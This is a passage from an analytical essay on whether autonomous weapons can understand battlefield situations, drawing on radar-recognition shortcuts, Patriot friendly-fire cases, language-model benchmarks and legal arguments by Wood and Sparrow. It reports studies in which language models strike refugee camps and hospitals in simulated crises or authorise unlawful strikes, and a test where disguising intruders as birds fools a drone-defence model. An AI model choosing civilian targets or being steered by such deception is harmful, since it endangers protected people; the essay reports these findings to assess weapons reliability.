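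Ordinary classifiers now score about 99% on MSTAR, but the score is misleading. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin border of ground. A network trained on the borders still identified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The background in MSTAR evidently differs from one vehicle to another, and networks can learn those differences.

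This shortcut fails when the background changes. Shaya trained a network on newer images of 40 civilian vehicles in two simple landscapes. It scored 97% on other images from those landscapes but only 23% in three new ones, which included a factory and a city. Showing the network only the vehicle raised this to 31%, so the background accounted for only part of the drop. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 17%.

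Good results can also hide a gap in the training data. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained on images of 30 vehicles from both a shallow and a steep angle, but on images of ten others from only the shallow angle. At the steep angle, it correctly identified 69% of the images of the 30 and 9% of the images of the ten. It labeled about 90% of the images of the ten as one of the 30. When no vehicle had steep-angle training images, accuracy was 22%, so adding those images for the 30 had made the network worse at recognizing the other ten. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to treat the steep angle itself as a sign that a vehicle was one of the 30.

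Shaya calls these errors confident, but the experiment recorded which label the network chose, not its confidence in that label. The network also had no "unknown" option. The proposed remedy is simple because the angle of an aircraft's own radar is known. Software can compare it with the angles in the library and send the image to an analyst if the difference is large. This doesn't require a better network, but it catches only the kinds of differences that someone has thought to check for.

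### DARPA's programme on novelty

Combat brings new behaviour and new rules as well as new objects. DARPA funded a research programme on this, SAIL-ON, from 2019 to 2023. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page says that AI did well at games with rigid rules but adapted poorly to the changes troops face, such as an enemy's surprise actions or unfamiliar terrain.

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten teams built AI agents and six other teams tested them, mostly in games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds. An agent would play a series of games, and at some point the rules or the surroundings would change without warning. In chess, for example, captured pieces might return to the board after a delay. The testers kept these changes secret from the builders. They recorded whether the agent reported a change only after one had happened, and how far its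 performance recovered.

The programme produced test methods, a classification of eight types of novelty, and agents that could adapt to some of them. Its lessons are more useful here than any single score:

- Some agents kept playing well without detecting anything, because their approach didn't depend on whatever had changed.
- Agents that could describe a novelty were not significantly better at adapting to it.
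- An agent that can act can also investigate, whereas one that only classifies images needs someone to tell it the right answers.
- In a related study using physical puzzles based on Angry Birds, people still did better than the agents.

These agents are several years old, so the comparison with people may be out of date. A bigger problem with applying the results to weapons is that the agents recovered over a series of games, and losing the first few did no harm. A weapon that adapts after several mistaken strikes has already killed people. It may not even receive feedback that the strikes were mistaken, because information about who was a civilian is scarce, as it is for soldiers.

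### The Marines in the cardboard box

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a test of a DARPA system for detecting people who approach a squad. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises his account. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach the sensor undetected. All eight succeeded, although Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, said that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

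Six days of one squad walking is very little training data, and Scharre warned that the result didn't show what AI could do by 2023. He drew the broader lesson that opponents will keep changing their behaviour.

A test for unfamiliar objects might not have helped, because such tests usually examine what the detector has already picked out, and this detector picked out nothing. It treated a moving box as background, but a sentry who heard giggling from the box would have looked inside. The same kind of failure could endanger civilians. If a weapon counts the people near a target before firing, and its detector recognises only people who are walking, it will not count a child playing in a box.

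### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot matched radar tracks against criteria that people had programmed, so the problem also affects systems that do not learn from data.

In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars:

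- The criteria for such missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them.
- The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic "friend or foe" signal, probably because the power supply to its transponder had failed. The Patriot counted silence as a sign of a hostile missile.
- The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it.
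- The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture.

The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

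Treating the aircraft as hostile because it didn't reply is another example of the closed-world assumption. A friendly aircraft may fail to reply if its transponder is broken.

On 2 April a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Two accounts of the case conflict, but both describe a crew responding to a missile that didn't exist. According to Scharre's earlier report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, electromagnetic interference probably created a false missile track. An operator then switched the battery to "ready", apparently unaware or forgetting that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once, and the missile somehow hit the jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile.

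The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each missile. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that because the coalition controlled the sky, "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British".

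That fact about the war should have made everyone doubt a hostile label, but the radar track did not contain it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that once the design assumptions no longer held, the soldiers could not question the sensor data.

The Patriot still did its main job, and the Board judged that it had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. But two of its 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The error rate per friendly aircraft observed was tiny, because there were perhaps millions of chances to make this mistake. A test with a few thousand aircraft might never have revealed the problem. CNAS (2026) reports that the US military in effect took the Patriot offline after the second shootdown.

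Friendly fire of this kind still happens. In March 2026 Kuwait mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, but no one died. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported days later that accounts differed on whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible.

### Unfamiliar, but what is it?

If a better system had flagged the ambulance as unknown, a weapon that attacks only what it has identified would have held fire, and the ambulance would have survived. This gain wouldn't require the weapon to understand anything about ambulances.

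But "unknown" could mean a new enemy vehicle, a tank covered in branches or a farmer's home-made trailer. The 2026 work on recognising drones by radar tries to sort unfamiliar drones into types. This could show that two drones are the same model, but not who is flying them or why. General-purpose AI models can often name an object that a specialised classifier has no label for, but the name alone isn't enough to decide what to do about it.

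Holding fire is not always safe either. If the Patriot had classified the plane as unknown instead of as a missile, the crew would still have had to decide within a minute whether to fire. They needed to know that Iraqi aircraft were hardly flying and that the plane was descending toward a friendly base.

Many of the worst errors involve nothing that a novelty detector would flag. In the Kabul strike, for example, a classifier could have labelled the car and every person correctly, and with justified confidence, without preventing the mistake.

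## Do systems that learn from data overcome the objection?

The analysts who watched the white Corolla in Kabul needed to know that families without running water carry it home in containers. A classifier with labels such as "car" and "person" cannot store such a fact, but a large language model can. It learns much of what people have written about water, families and cars by being trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Vision-language models also accept images. If these models can bring up relevant everyday knowledge when it is needed, the understanding objection loses much of its philosophical support.

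### How a model finds what is relevant

Suppose a language model receives this text: "Men are firing rifles from a rooftop. The national team won an hour ago. The shooting is probably". To continue sensibly, it has to connect the shooting with the football result, though nobody has given it a rule that does so. It works roughly like this:

1. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers.
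2. From each token's numbers it calculates a query, which works like a search request, and a key, which works like an index entry.
3. It compares the latest token's query with the key of every token so far. The closer the match, the higher the score.
4. The softmax formula, which classifiers use to choose a label, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
5. The latest token takes in information from the other tokens in proportion to these weights.

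The model repeats this many times, in dozens of layers, before it predicts the next token. Engineers call the mechanism attention. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$w_{ij} = \dfrac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$

where $q$ is a query, $k$ a key and $d$ the length of each. If "won", "rifles" and "rooftop" were the only words to compare and scored 3, 2 and −1, their weights would be 72%, 27% and 1%. Training sets the numbers that produce the queries and keys, by adjusting them slightly whenever a prediction is off. In a vision-language model, patches of the image become tokens too, so the orange tip of a toy gun can receive a large weight.

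Jerry Fodor wanted to know how it occurs to someone that football might be relevant. In this example the text mentions the match. But a current model asked why men might fire rifles from a rooftop can suggest weddings and football victories without any hint, because people have written about both. This substantially answers Fodor, even if it isn't the kind of explanation he was looking for.

### Solved, avoided or inherited?

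Klincewicz conceded that the frame problem might arise only for programs that reason with symbols and rules. In 2015 he thought sophisticated programs of any other kind were "merely a promissory note", and he left machine learning out of his argument. He expected a solution to need many search algorithms, each designed for one kind of situation, such as a hostage-taking or a fight in dense forest. Language models, by contrast, apply the same few operations to every kind of situation, and their complexity lies in billions of learned numbers.

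Attention does not meet Daniel Dennett's requirement that a system ignore most of what it knows without examining it first. A standard model compares the latest token with everything in its input, relevant or not, so an input of 100,000 tokens requires 100,000 comparisons for each query. In this respect, a language model resembles Deep Blue more than it resembles Dreyfus's chess master. The model still finishes because each comparison takes very little computation and the input is finite, whereas Dennett's robot faced an endless list of implications.

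Recent writers disagree about what this achieves. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turned the frame problem into a written question and put it to 13 language models, several of which answered well. This is weak evidence, because a written question has already reduced the world to a few paragraphs, and Dennett's story was probably in the models' training data. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that learned models inherit a "prediction frame problem", since they are limited to their training data and can't keep learning as they go. The learned numbers in most models do stay fixed during use, but a model can also use new facts in its input, as it does with the football result.

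Hubert Dreyfus hoped for a machine that would never face the frame problem. Physics World's *Why Artificial Intelligence Has Brought Scientists and Philosophers Together* reports his claim that AI built on Heidegger's ideas doesn't just ignore or solve the problem but "shows why it doesn't occur". In the 1992 edition of his book, he accepted that neural networks escape the regress of rules but doubted that they would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits more than one pattern, and he thought a network would settle on the pattern people see only if it shared much of our body, needs and surroundings.

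He and his brother illustrated this with a story about army researchers who trained a network to find tanks among trees and discovered it had learned to respond to the lighting in the photographs. Nobody seems to have traced the story to a documented experiment, but the radar network that identified vehicles from the ground around them made the same kind of mistake.

Language models are a partial answer to this doubt. They are trained on text people wrote, which already reflects what people notice and care about, so a machine may not need a body to learn from people who have one. The answer is less convincing for images, because a photograph doesn't record which parts of the scene mattered to anyone.

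Language models routinely find many of the relevant facts without checking every fact or having someone list the relevant ones. This defeats the best argument for the in-principle version of the objection, which was that no program could do so. Only tests can show whether language models do it reliably enough for a weapon.

### Noticing what has changed

Learned systems have helped much less with tracking what has changed than with finding what is relevant. They do handle the old textbook cases. A current model given a prompt in which someone paints a red object blue and carries it into the garden will give the object's colour as blue, without any frame axioms. That answer is very likely to be right but is not guaranteed, as it would be with Raymond Reiter's formulas if the lists behind them were complete.

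But skill at finding relevant facts doesn't help if the input is out of date. A language model that read the target database before the Minab strike would have found the same outdated entry that people did. It might have noticed the error if someone had also given it recent images. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that the school's colourful murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years. People also depend on up-to-date information, so this weakness is not specific to machines.

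If a new report contradicts an old one, a model has to work out which to believe. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 136 written scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. It asked nine language models to command one side and scored the quality of each decision from 0 to 1.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.84 with complete information and 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of it. Its score fell to 0.48 when they instead replaced 40% of the tactical details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The models tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction, though caution would have been wiser. Because the researchers planted the conflicting reports, the experiment is closer to a test of deception than of ordinary change, but a commander faces both and can't always tell them apart.

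### Common-sense tests that machines have passed

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd published a sentence about city councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Readers know that "they" means the councilmen, and that it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". Another computer scientist, Hector Levesque, later proposed using collections of such sentences to test common sense. The best program in a 2016 contest scored 58%. By 2019 language models trained on similar sentences were scoring over 90%, and researchers concluded that passing the test required less common sense than they had expected.

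DARPA also worked on the problem. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) describes DARPA's Mind's Eye programme of 2010, which aimed to equip uncrewed ground vehicles with a "smart camera" that could report what people were doing, as well as what objects were present. In 2019 DARPA started the Machine Common Sense programme. One approach was to build software that learned about objects and people as infants do, and to test it with experiments from developmental psychology. The other was to build software that learned common sense by reading the web, which is close to what language models later did on a far larger scale.

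ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of handling unfamiliar situations. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

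Anyone who cited the March result as evidence for the present-day version of the objection would have had to withdraw it within eight months. But the games, like DARPA's earlier tests on novelty, let a player fail and try again, which a weapon can't safely do.

### Right once, or right every time?

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), by contrast, asked easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model had got it wrong, and kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original version. They then put every question to each of 18 models six times.

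The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. For a stricter score, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in total. On that measure the same five averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

Small error rates add up quickly. If each judgment is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance that $n$ judgments in a row are all right is $p^n$. For 20 judgments at 97%, that is $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%.

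| Chance that each judgment is right | 20 in a row | 100 in a row | 1,000 in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 54% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The assumption of independence was nearly right across the variants in a group, because a model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others, but it was wrong across repeated attempts at the same question. About half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model failed all six times, so asking again would not have helped.

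Different models also tended to fail the same questions. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. An army that used a second model to check the first would therefore catch fewer mistakes than it might expect. Two models that were each wrong 3% of the time would both be wrong 0.09% of the time if their errors were independent, but 3% of the time if their errors always coincided.

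Dependence between judgments changes how mistakes cluster but not their average number, which is 0.6 in 20 judgments at 97% accuracy. In the extreme case, a weapon would judge all 20 streets correctly 97% of the time and misjudge all 20 the rest of the time. Similarly, a thousand drones running copies of one model could all make the same mistake if they encountered the same misleading sight.

The 97% figure does not carry over directly to weapons. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already got wrong, so the figure understates how well models do on easy questions. But a battlefield is harder to interpret than a picture of mugs, and it contains people trying to cause mistakes. Also, a wrong judgment leads to an unlawful killing only if the weapon fires because of it.

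On the comparative version of the objection, the study is less favorable to people than its title suggests. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had already dropped the questions that most raters failed. If errors were independent, a rater with that accuracy would answer 20 questions in a row correctly only about 15% of the time. The comparison with the models is rough because the raters and the models did not answer exactly the same set of questions, but the result does show that people can't be assumed to be perfectly reliable at easy tasks.

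The human raters were most accurate on visual questions, where the models were least accurate. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Partly hidden objects were a frequent cause. General Chiarelli wanted soldiers at checkpoints to count the heads in approaching cars. A machine doing this would have to count partly hidden people through a windscreen.

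More time to reason barely helped with vision. Raising the effort setting of one Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from low to high increased its strict score from 67% to 70% on vision tasks, compared with 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

Dreyfus would have expected machines to be good at logic and bad at seeing, but the gap between the two is closing too fast to be evidence of a permanent limit. The strict vision score of OpenAI's best model rose from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

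Some of the errors resemble the failures of Dennett's robots. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and either solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. Dennett made the same complaint about programs that relied on stereotypes. Paralysis was rarer, but in 2% of its attempts Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its word limit before answering.

### Knowing the law and applying it

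*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 models, none of them recent, on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best model scored 95.4%. One question describes an attack on an important target that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer restates the rules on excessive harm and feasible precautions but leaves open whether 15 deaths would be excessive. A high score therefore shows that a model can recall the rules, which Ronald Arkin's ethical governor could also store. It does little to weaken an objection about applying them.

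The scenarios used by Li and colleagues come closer to application. They include human shields, protected buildings and infrastructure that both civilians and soldiers use. The table shows how often five of the nine models complied with the applicable legal constraints and how often they mentioned them.

| Model | Complied | Mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% |
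| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small) | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small) | 31.0% | 25.4% |

The two columns rise and fall together, and the researchers concluded that most violations came from failing to notice a constraint. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. This is the relevance problem again in a learned system, because the scenario contained the fact that mattered and the model didn't use it. Having models reason step by step before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

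Even 92% would be alarming in a weapon, so these results support the present-day version of the objection, at least for models from early 2026. But the results have two weaknesses. Three of the nine language models under test also graded the answers, using checklists written by legal experts. No human officers took the test, so the results don't show whether people would have complied more often.

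In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied which targets language models choose to attack. In each of 90 simulated crises, copies of one model played six countries over 14 turns and picked actions from a list. Gemini 2.5 struck at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

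The list labelled its targets with names such as "Refugee Camp" and "Civilian Hospital", so the models had not misidentified them when they selected them for attack. Better situational understanding would not have prevented this. Someone who fully answers the understanding objection still has to show that a machine will act on what it recognises.

### The view from a drone

Whoever writes a scenario has already done part of the model's task by putting the scene into words. *MM-UAVBench* (2025) instead tested models on images and video from low-flying drones, and gave people the same kinds of questions.

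| Task | People | Best model overall (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | 80% | 55% | 25% |
| Analysing intent | 89% | 50% | 25% |
| Predicting what happens next | 100% | 68% | 24% |
| Reading text in the scene | 77% | 82% | 25% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between people and machines, and in late 2025 it supported the comparative version of the objection. The model was better than people at reading signs but far worse at working out what someone was trying to do, the skill needed in the case of the mother and the toy guns. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), an earlier test on target recognition, found that the leading models then were right about 55% to 65% of the time.

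Both sets of results are old for this field. Vision scores have risen quickly since then, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do much better. A new comparison would need to give models and people the same images. It should also include people who know the place, because human crews misread the situations in Kabul and Uruzgan.

### Deception, speed and small computers

An enemy can exploit a model's weaknesses. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulated a team of drones defending an area against intruders, in airspace shared with birds and civilian drones. A language model decided which contacts to pursue, based on a picture of each and a description of its movement. A strong model, GPT-6.1 Sol, identified the intruders well enough that it never lost a defender to a bird or civilian drone.

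The researchers then changed the intruders' pictures to photographs of real drones built from stuffed birds. The share of decisions in which the strong model ignored the intruders rose from 1% to 59% in one role and from 16% to 61% in another. Two of the four photographs showed the bird in somebody's hand, and none showed it flying. The model also received each intruder's speed, which was often too high for any bird or civilian drone. The speed should have settled the matter, and the model's attention mechanism had compared it with the rest of the input, but in most cases it did not change the decision.

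When one sentence was added to the instructions, warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds, the figures fell to 0% and 25%. The same warning helped a cheaper model much less. So the strong model could use the relevant fact once a person had pointed it out. The test used only five starting positions, and the disguise led the defenders to ignore attackers rather than attack innocent people. An enemy who wanted to discredit an army could try the reverse and make civilians look like a threat.

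Speed is another limit. The strong model took a median of 5.7 seconds to answer, while the drones' flight controls needed an update every tenth of a second. Ullah and colleagues paused the simulation each time to let the model finish. At the checkpoint, a car travelling at 80 km/h reached the soldiers' line in 6.8 seconds, so a system that took 5.7 seconds to judge the driver would have about one second left to act.

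Models of this size also run in data centres, which a drone can't reach when the enemy jams its radio. The drone then needs a smaller model that fits on its own computer. Engineers often compress models to make them fit, for example by storing each learned number in 4 bits instead of 16. Li and colleagues ran three small models on a gaming laptop. At 16 bits, the models took about 30 seconds per decision and complied with the law 31% to 38.5% of the time. At 4 bits, they still took 17 to 20 seconds and complied only 7.5% to 14.5% of the time.

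Small models can do well at narrow tasks. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), the Drone AI Team at NAVER Cloud trained a model with 2 billion parameters on examples of drone flying. Its success rate in simulation rose from 0% to 31%, and in real flight it did better than the leading general models. But the model only had to steer a drone towards things, follow them or search for them. Software that follows a man very well can still be very bad at judging whether he is a lawful target, and an army that tested only the flying might not find this out.

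For now, a weapon can't easily match the reliability of the largest models while also deciding quickly and working without a radio link. This limitation supports the present-day version of the objection more strongly than any test score from a model running in a data centre. It may not last, because the cost of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling quickly.

### Why Anthropic refused

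Reliability was also central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the leading models were not yet reliable enough to run such weapons, and that without proper oversight they could not be trusted to show the judgment of trained troops. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, and offered to help with research to improve their reliability.

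The Pentagon answered that it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but had to be free to use the models for every lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered Anthropic to be designated a "supply chain risk", which led other government suppliers to reconsider their contracts with it, Gizmodo reported. A federal court in California has since found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld another, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

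Amodei's argument is the present-day version of the understanding objection, though he did not say that a machine could never make these judgments. The Pentagon argued mainly about who should set the limits, and did not produce error rates to show that the models were good enough. The published tests favour Anthropic on whether they are. Its own Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93% of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on one try, and its strict score was 74%. But no public test has compared a weapon run by Claude, or any similar model, with soldiers doing the same job.

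In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law, think both sides were arguing about the wrong systems. They call the companies' red lines "a remarkably low bar" because the lines leave out software that suggests targets for people to approve. The United States used language models this way in Iran. The companies' safety tests don't cover the law of war, and tests of a model alone can't show how it will affect tired people who have seconds to check its output. In Gaza, some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds per target.

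Their criticism is serious because the case for allowing these systems depends on people checking their suggestions. The United States credits its targeting software with about 1,000 targets a day in Iran. If 97% of the suggestions were right, each day's list would contain about 30 mistakes, and reviewers with 20 seconds per target would have to find them.

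## Can limits on where and when a weapon is used replace understanding?

Someone who decides beforehand where, when and against what a weapon may operate can add much more understanding to a decision than a reviewer with 20 seconds per target, who adds little. This suggests the most practical reply to the objection that weapons lack understanding, which is that the commander understands the situation and the weapon only has to do a narrow task within it. For example, an officer who knows that a stretch of desert contains enemy radars and nobody except their crews can release a Harpy there, though it can only match radar signals. Ronald Arkin's narrow missions for robots rely on the same idea.

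Even on this view, someone must understand the context, and the machine may be unable to. But that person does not have to be involved when the weapon selects its target, so the argument depends on how much a commander can know in advance.

### Attacks, not weapons

Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics in Hamburg, gives the legal version of this reply in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. The law of war imposes duties on people, not on their equipment. A rifle can't tell a soldier from a civilian, and the law doesn't require it to, because that is the job of the person firing it. Wood thinks the same holds for an autonomous weapon, and that a commander should ask what it does reliably, what it does badly, and whom it is likely to hit where it will be used, rather than whether it can distinguish civilians from soldiers in general.

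For example, some anti-tank weapons find targets by sound or ground vibrations, and may mistake an excavator for a tank. That doesn't matter where there are no excavators. Wood argues that even where there are some, the attack may still be lawful if destroying the tanks is important enough, the expected harm isn't excessive, and no weapon that discriminates better is available.

Wood's main test case is the enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill them all, while a drone would shoot three to five of them, mostly cleaners and secretaries, after mistaking mops and telephones for guns. Wood supposes that destroying the headquarters would justify up to 20 civilian deaths, so the commander may use the bomb. He concludes that the commander may also use the drone, and normally must.

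Wood asks who would violate the rule of distinction, and when, if the drone aimed at cleaners. He argues that the commander doesn't violate it at launch, because the commander directs the drone at the headquarters, which is a military objective. He also argues that the drone doesn't violate it when it shoots a cleaner, because the drone isn't an agent. In law an attack is an act of violence, and Wood holds that a drone doesn't act any more than an artillery shell does.

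### From fewer deaths to a lawful attack

The fact that the drone kills fewer people does not show that it is lawful, because the law also forbids making civilians the object of attack, however few of them die. Suppose the commander sent soldiers into the building with orders to shoot anyone holding something long and thin, knowing that some of these people would be cleaners. It would be strange to call the cleaners' deaths incidental, even if the soldiers killed fewer civilians than the bomb would have.

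Wood could answer that soldiers, unlike drones, are agents who can look again before they fire. But if the drone makes no decisions, then the commander chose a rule that picks out people with mops as targets. That makes the commander responsible for the shooting, but it doesn't establish whether the shooting was permissible.

Wood's case for preferring the drone is still persuasive if the bomb is the only alternative. With ten civilians inside, the bomb kills all of them, while the drone gives each an average 50% to 70% chance of survival, so a law that allowed the bomb and forbade the drone would leave them worse off.

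Wood acknowledges that some scholars and the International Criminal Court would forbid both. They hold that the bombing itself violates distinction, because the commander knows he can't destroy the headquarters without killing the civilians. Wood rejects this view because it would let an army protect any target by putting hostages inside.

The commander may also have other choices. In Wood's description, the drone recognises uniforms reliably enough to find every soldier, but it shoots cleaners because it also fires at people who seem to be armed. If the commander could turn off that second criterion, the drone would kill the same soldiers and few if any civilians, and the duty to minimise civilian harm would require him to turn it off. He might also be able to have an operator confirm each target on video. An attacker can use the comparison with the bomb to excuse the drone's mistakes only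 if he has no feasible way to prevent them.

The argument also depends on the building being a single objective with clear boundaries and a roughly known number of people inside. A town, by contrast, can contain several separate military targets, and *Additional Protocol I* forbids bombarding it as though they were one. Wood accepts that a weapon with no limits on time or area could endanger large areas.

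### Tight and long leashes

How long a weapon operates alone is central to Sparrow's analysis of weapons that can't reliably recognise surrender. A weapon on a "tight leash" strikes soon after release, choosing among a few targets that the person launching it is already watching. That person can check whether any are surrendering. A weapon on a "long leash" travels or waits for a long time and may attack targets that nobody had singled out. Sparrow's example is an uncrewed submarine sent to attack all military shipping in a wide area.

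He treats a torpedo as a weapon on a tight leash, although the American Mk 48 may run for 40 minutes at maximum range. If the target ship surrenders during the run, its destruction is a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a lawful target at launch.

Much more can change in forty minutes in a town. Suppose a commander sees four enemy soldiers with rifles at a crossroads, and nobody else. He releases a drone to attack armed people there. Then the following happens.

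| Time since release | What has changed | Lawful targets present | Protected people who may look armed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | Shellfire has knocked one soldier unconscious beside his rifle | 3 | 1 |
| 40 minutes | Two more have raised their hands, with rifles still on their backs | 1 | 3 |
| 2 hours | The fourth has fled, a patrol has collected the others, and a shopkeeper is guarding his shop with a rifle | 0 | 1 |
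| 6 hours | Two children have arrived with toy guns | 0 | 3 |

The commander judged the scene correctly, but two hours later the drone must spare everyone it might attack. Sparrow points out that the risk of hitting surrendered soldiers doesn't grow in proportion to time, because somebody usually takes them away eventually. In a town, though, new people keep arriving.

Whether a time limit on a weapon's use is strict or loose depends on how fast the scene changes. To take two invented examples, if half of what a commander knows about a street goes out of date every 20 minutes, only a quarter still holds after 40 minutes. If half of what the commander knows about a radar site goes out of date every 30 days, about 99% still holds after 12 hours. A commander who sets a time limit is implicitly guessing how fast this knowledge will go out of date.

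Sparrow also noticed that if an autonomous weapon is only a weapon, as Wood holds, then launching it is most naturally seen as an attack on everything it might strike. The more potential targets the weapon has, the greater the chance that the commander is attacking someone who has surrendered. Wood's premise that machines never attack anyone therefore helps the commander in the headquarters case but counts against a commander who sends a weapon on a long patrol.

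Sparrow sees two possible objections to giving a weapon wide freedom to operate, even if the risk is low. The duty to take precautions may be owed to each person in danger, in which case a favourable average calculated at launch would not fulfil it. A commander who knows that his weapon can't recognise surrender may also come close to ordering that there be no survivors, even if he wishes the weapon were better.

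Sparrow compares these weapons to naval mines. A 1907 treaty bans free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour, but modern tethered mines remain legal although they can't recognise surrender. He is undecided about weapons left to operate for months. He can imagine accepting a low enough risk, but still feels it would be wrong to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

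### Four kinds of limit

Commanders can limit what a weapon attacks, where it operates, for how long, and whether a person watches it.

| Limit | Where it works | What goes wrong in a town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target type | A ship's gun fires only at objects with the speed and heading of an incoming missile | "Armed person" also describes shopkeepers and wounded fighters |
| Area | An anti-submarine weapon stays in deep water far from civilian shipping | Civilians live in the area where the enemy is |
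| Duration | A crew switches the gun to automatic only during a missile attack | Children can arrive within minutes |
| Human presence | The crew watches the radar and can stop the gun | Walls hide people from the operator, who may have many drones to watch |

Anti-submarine warfare is the best case for limits. Sparrow describes an American mine, the CAPTOR, that released a torpedo at submarines but targeted them only underwater. A submarine can surrender by surfacing, which would also stop it from being a target, so the mine didn't have to recognise the surrender. The limit would not have protected a crew that tried to surrender by underwater telephone while submerged.

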